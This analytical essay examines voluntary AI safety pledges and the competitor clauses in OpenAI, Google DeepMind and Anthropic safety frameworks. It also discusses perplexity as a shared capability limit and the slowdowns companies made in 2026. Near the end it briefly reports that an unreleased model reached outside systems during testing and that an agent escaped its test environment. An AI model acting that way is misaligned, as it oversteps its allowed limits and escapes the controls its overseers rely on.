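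Some companies seem to have favoured the less demanding texts. Meta signed the accord that its chief executive had drafted, but stayed out of the Paris Call, whose signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. It had already refused the European Union's code. Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral signed the declaration that calls for outside evaluation "where appropriate", but not the one that requires an auditor. Both companies that skipped the accord were willing to be associated with the Dumfries House text, which makes the fewest demands of all.

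Avoiding obligations doesn't explain why Google stayed out of the Paris Call. Google already published reports on its models, so the main promise would have required little extra work, and it had signed the EU code, which is more demanding and is backed by law. It may have stayed out because its home government did, or because it saw no benefit in signing another text. Anthropic and OpenAI signed every text, which companies trying to minimise their obligations would not do unless they expected to meet the terms anyway.

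The theory is hard to test because almost any choice can look like the less burdensome one afterwards. If Microsoft had signed the accord and skipped the Paris Call, one could say it preferred a private audit to public disclosure. To test the theory properly, a researcher would have to estimate how burdensome each pledge would be for each company before it chose. Suppose one company already publishes its test results but has no auditor, and another has an auditor but doesn't publish its results. If companies choose the less burdensome pledge, the first should sign the Paris Call and skip the accord, and the second should do the reverse. Enough correct predictions of this kind would show that companies use pledges to advertise what they already do.

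### Several texts on the same subject

The overlap could still help establish a norm. Outside testing appears in some form in the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments, the accord and the Paris Call. The governments behind those texts were the Biden and Trump administrations, Britain, South Korea and France. A company that objects to outside testing in 2027 will have trouble calling it one politician's idea. A lawyer could also cite all four texts to argue that outside testing is an industry consensus, which matters under the American state laws.

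But the lawyer would then have to explain what the consensus is. The 2023 text called for the company's own staff and outside experts to do testing before release. The accord calls for an auditor who checks the company's monitoring and reports to its board. Under the Paris Call, an evaluator tests the model when appropriate, and some of the findings become public. These are different jobs, so the texts agree only that outsiders should look at something. That is considerably weaker than agreement on what they should look at, which a small company would need in order to know what it had to buy.

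Overlap also makes it easier to refuse any one pledge. If the accord were the only text, a reporter could ask Amazon why it rejected safety commitments. As things stand, Amazon can answer that it signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, published a framework on time, and contributed to the Dumfries House Principles. All of that is true, and none of it is an external audit. **Each additional pledge gives a company another respectable answer to the question of why it didn't sign the others.**

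The newer texts do little to hold companies to the older ones. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but companies could sign it without showing that they had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Mistral AI, which was missing from METR's list after the Seoul deadline, signed in Paris alongside companies that had met the deadline.

### What buyers pay attention to

Customers could penalize companies for not signing, without any help from governments. The adoption of Chinese models in the United States is a fairly direct test, because many of their developers have signed none of these pledges. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House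 chairmen*. Start-ups and large firms were choosing the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and capable. Examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told reporters that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called very good, fast and cheap, and that it used OpenAI's newest models less in its live products. By then OpenAI had signed both major sets of commitments, and Alibaba had signed neither. If Airbnb considered those signatures at all, price and speed mattered more to it.

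The two chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure because they were concerned about security and the developers' nationality. Such a ban would exclude both Zhipu, which signed in Seoul, and Alibaba, which didn't.

Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models had risen from 12% to 32% since 2023, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 25%. The two American companies had signed the same pledges on the same days, so signing can't explain this shift either. Menlo attributed it to Anthropic's better performance, especially at writing code.

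This is not very surprising, because the pledges mostly protect people other than the companies buying the models. Airbnb would suffer if a model leaked its guests' data or gave them wrong answers, and it can test for both. It would bear only a tiny part of the harm if somebody used the same model to help make a biological weapon. If a signatory's model cost Airbnb $10 million a year and an equally good one from a non-signatory cost $2 million, the signature would have to be worth $8 million a year to Airbnb, even though most of the benefit would go to other people. A company that uses an open-weight model also runs it on machines it controls, and may feel that the developer's later conduct hardly concerns it.

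Buyers seem to care about credentials that an outsider has checked. Amazon's cloud business announced in November 2024 that it had a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and Anthropic announced its own two months later. Both present the certificate to customers as a reason to trust them. Suppliers probably wouldn't pay auditors for a certificate that no customer asked about. So the market could in principle penalize careless companies, but the penalty would fall on those without the certificate, whether or not they had signed the voluntary commitments.

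### What Chinese developers have promised one another

Alibaba and DeepSeek count as non-signers only if Chinese commitments are left out. In December 2024 they and fifteen other Chinese companies, including Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body with close ties to the Chinese government. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and fund research on frontier risks.

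A month later, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, compared this text with the Seoul commitments and found that Chinese and Western companies were converging on similar promises. The Chinese text was less strict on one important point, since it set no deadline for companies to publish limits on risk.

Seven months after Seoul, companies that had stayed out promised their trade association many of the same practices, which gives some support to the view that norms spread. The promises may also have been similar because red-teaming and safety teams were familiar ideas by 2024, and because Chinese rules in force since August 2023 already required a security assessment before many chatbots could be released to the public. A company that already has to meet a regulator's requirements gives up little by promising its trade association that it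 will meet them.

American buyers appear to know or care as little about this pledge as about the others. None of the reasons Chesky gave for choosing Qwen concerned what Alibaba had promised in Beijing.

### Companies that do the work without signing

If a practice has become a standard, we would expect even companies that have promised nothing to adopt it. One of a few possible examples comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that never joined the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The framework sets out warning levels and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, much as the Seoul text asked of its signatories. Both organisations knew the Western frameworks well, so this is decent evidence that the idea spread beyond the signatories. It is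 weaker evidence about companies, because the laboratory doesn't have commercial rivals or a sales target.

DeepSeek comes closer to having faced a consequence for staying out. When *Nature* published a paper on its R1 model in September 2025, the paper included an account of the model's safety that was missing from the version DeepSeek released in January. The journal's reviewers had asked for more detail. *Nature* withheld publication, which DeepSeek wanted, until the non-signer provided something like the safety reports that companies promised the White House in 2023.

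Microsoft's draft code is weaker evidence than it seems that companies writing their own rules while refusing someone else's are following a norm. The code came before the accord, so it can't have been a response to it, and Microsoft had been publishing safety commitments since at least 2023.

The coming year offers a much better opportunity, because Microsoft and Amazon are outside the accord and the Illinois audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028. If either company hires a safety auditor during 2027, researchers should find out when and why it began looking. A search that started before 29 September 2026 would be unrelated to the accord, and one that started in November 2027 would probably be preparation for the Illinois requirement.

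It would be good evidence that the accord was becoming a standard if a company that had no plans to hire an auditor when the six signed had hired one by the summer of 2027, and could show that customers, insurers or its own directors had asked why it lacked what its competitors had. Bid documents and board papers would record those requests. If both companies go through the year without an auditor and keep their contracts and White House invitations, the accord will not have become a standard even for the two non-signers whose absence was widely noticed.

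## Whether early signatories hold firm when rivals do not follow

A pledge can also weaken if the first signatories relax their own commitments because others haven't joined. The White House pledges don't seem to contain a clause that allows this, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written something like one into their safety frameworks, the kind of document that companies promised at Seoul.

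### What the frameworks make conditional on competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it did this to respond to shifts among frontier developers. Before making an adjustment, it would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

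Suppose a rival's chatbot freely helps people make a dangerous virus. OpenAI's filters would then prevent less harm, because anyone they block could use the rival's chatbot instead, but they would still get in the way of biologists with legitimate questions. The condition about overall risk also becomes weaker, because once dangerous help is available elsewhere, almost any single relaxation of OpenAI's safeguards adds only a little risk.

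The clause drew criticism within days, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics (Fortune, 2025). The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, that it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind's condition was broader, and it listed no conditions like OpenAI's. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said some safeguards would be much less valuable to society unless every relevant developer applied them, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company has updated the framework twice since. In September 2025 it sharpened its definitions of dangerous capabilities and explained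 its risk assessments in more detail. In April 2026 it added a new tier called tracked capability levels in the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The company explained both updates as changes to how it measures danger and did not cite competitors' actions as a reason.

Anthropic made the largest change. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, as Semafor described it, the company would stop training a model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." A footnote in the October 2024 version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

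Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The two can differ greatly. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their model weights to roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, which commits it to making an effort rather than to reaching a particular level.

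Anthropic says it gave up a promise because, if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what competitors might do. This is the clearest sign in these texts that a standard can fail because early signatories abandon their own commitments.

American state laws probably don't prevent a developer from relaxing its commitments when rivals don't follow. California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, but a developer that uses a clause in the framework allowing this is still following it. Anthropic also deals separately with legal requirements that differ from its policy, and OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union.

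### When Anthropic promises to tighten

Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic also promises to become stricter in response to competitors. An appendix to its policy describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
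- **All its close competitors are careful.** It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a much better safeguard.** If Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

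The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race where one competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries people most. Anthropic could go ahead in that case by arguing that its models add little to an existing danger. If that argument played a major part in the decision, the company would have to publish an analysis comparing itself with its competitors, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve. According to a sentence added in April 2026, Anthropic may also pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't have to.

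These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the same threshold.

### Two companies and three kinds of promise

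Suppose company A's framework requires 10 weeks of testing before each release, and company B tests for 4. Whichever company tests longer loses $10 million in sales to the other for each extra week. A might keep to 10 weeks whatever B does. It might have a clause that lets it cut its testing to one week more than B's. Or it might have that clause and also promise to match B if B tests longer. The table shows what B gains or loses in each case.

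| B tests for | A always tests for 10 weeks | A may relax | A may relax and promises to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | +$60 million | +$10 million (A tests for 5) | +$10 million (A tests for 5) |
| 10 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | −$20 million | −$20 million | 0 (A tests for 12) |

Moving from 4 weeks to 10 costs B $60 million if A never relaxes, but only $10 million if A relaxes whenever B is careless. The best argument for clauses that let a company relax in this way is that they take away most of what a rival gains by lagging behind. They may also be more honest, since a company under enough commercial pressure would probably relax anyway. OpenAI has at least told the public in advance when it might, and promised to announce it.

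But the benefit depends on B responding. If B stays at 4 weeks, the two companies together do 9 weeks of testing instead of 14. If B then cuts its testing to 2 weeks, A may cut to 3. A remains slightly more careful than B, as OpenAI's clause would require, but B's choices determine how much testing both companies do. The table also assumes that A returns to 10 weeks once B gets there, which a clause that only permits relaxing may not require. If A stayed at 5, B would lose $50 million by moving to 10 and would have good reason not to move.

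Only the promise to match helps a company that wants to do more than A already does. If B tests for 12 weeks, it loses $20 million without the promise and nothing with it. Anthropic's appendix comes closest to this, but its promise to copy a single competitor's better safeguard excludes delay. Anthropic therefore might not match two more weeks of testing before release unless all its close competitors were careful too.

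Anthropic's recommendations also offer developers a small reward for joining a common regime. Those covered by it wouldn't have to protect their model weights from each other, so they could spend less on security. The saving would be limited because they would still have to keep out foreign intelligence services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a reason for early signatories to hold firm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. After a few had done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in the practice. If good examples have that much influence, an early signatory should keep its safeguards whatever its rivals do, because relaxing them would lose that influence. However, this is one executive's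 account of his own company, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision in February to stop promising the most demanding safeguards on its own.

### The proposal for shared limits

If every leading company accepted the same limit at the same time, none would have to go first. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on shared limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human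 control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make."

They argued for common rules for the same reason that companies include competitor clauses, which is that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They suggested only that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

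For the measure itself, they back perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. A language model predicts text by giving a probability to each possible next word. The perplexity of its predictions is

perplexity = e^L, where L is the average of −ln(p)

and p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. L is called the loss, and companies track it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

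Pachocki published OpenAI's own results, although he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He also quotes a METR staff member who wasn't sure it was exactly the right one, but preferred it to computing power alone, which the American state laws use. The staff member's reason was that so much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

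Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not account for reinforcement learning, where models practise tasks such as writing code. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

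Suppose two companies agree to train no model with a perplexity below 6. Both stop at 6, but one then gives its model ten times as much practice at programming as the other. Both have kept the agreement, even though one company's model is now far better at programming. Kaplan's objection means that a company could respect a limit on loss alone without slowing down very much. It doesn't rule out a limit based partly on loss, and Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements.

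### How a company could tell that a rival had kept its side

All these arrangements depend on companies knowing what their rivals are doing. OpenAI's clause applies when another company's system is "high-risk", and Anthropic's first two promises depend on whether competitors have, or will soon have, a highly capable model. If each company uses its own tests, one may count a rival's model as dangerous when the rival doesn't.

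Perplexity becomes a shared measure only if companies calculate it the same way. The same model might have a perplexity of 5 on news articles and 9 on poetry. If company A reports 6 on news and company B reports 7 on poetry, B's model may well be better. The companies would need to use the same text, divide it into words or parts of words in the same way, and make sure none of their models had been trained on it.

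Measures of capability such as perplexity, however accurate, don't show whether a company guards its model weights properly or tests for misuse. Anthropic concedes in its appendix that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether one of its promises applies, and would have to use its best judgement. If A wrongly believes that B tests for only 4 weeks when it tests for 10, A may cut its own testing to 5 weeks, and B would then lose $50 million by keeping its commitment.

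Outsiders with access to several companies could reduce such mistakes. Amodei wants evaluators with "employee-like access" inside every frontier developer, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If the same evaluators worked at each company, they could confirm that a rival had a safeguard without disclosing how it worked. This would require Google to change its approach. An analysis of its current text, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

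### Slowing down without a promise from rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, although no rival had agreed to do the same. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its test environment. It said this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

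Anthropic announced its delay on the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

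The longer a company keeps a rule like the 14-day wait, the further it falls behind rivals without one. If each model takes 90 days to build using the previous one, a company that waits 14 days each time completes about three and a half models a year, compared with about four for a company that doesn't wait.

These decisions are evidence against the view that no leading company will slow down unless its rivals do. But OpenAI had its own failures to fix and might have had to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before its announcement, so it could afford to slow down for six weeks more easily than most companies. Neither case shows what a company does after a less careful rival starts taking its customers.

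A company publicly invoking one of the competitor clauses would be the best evidence that early signatories relax their commitments when others don't follow. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so it should give a date, name the safeguard and provide some account of what the rival had done. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which should include a comparison with competitors if the company ever relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to existing danger.

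Evidence that a company held firm would take longer to collect, because the safeguard has to put the company at a disadvantage and a rival has to go without it long enough to benefit. Anthropic's 14-day wait could become such a case. If OpenAI and Google adopt nothing similar, and Anthropic still observes the wait at the end of 2027 after losing ground to them, an early signatory will have held firm alone. If Anthropic drops the wait and cites its competitors as the reason, the less careful companies will have set the standard.
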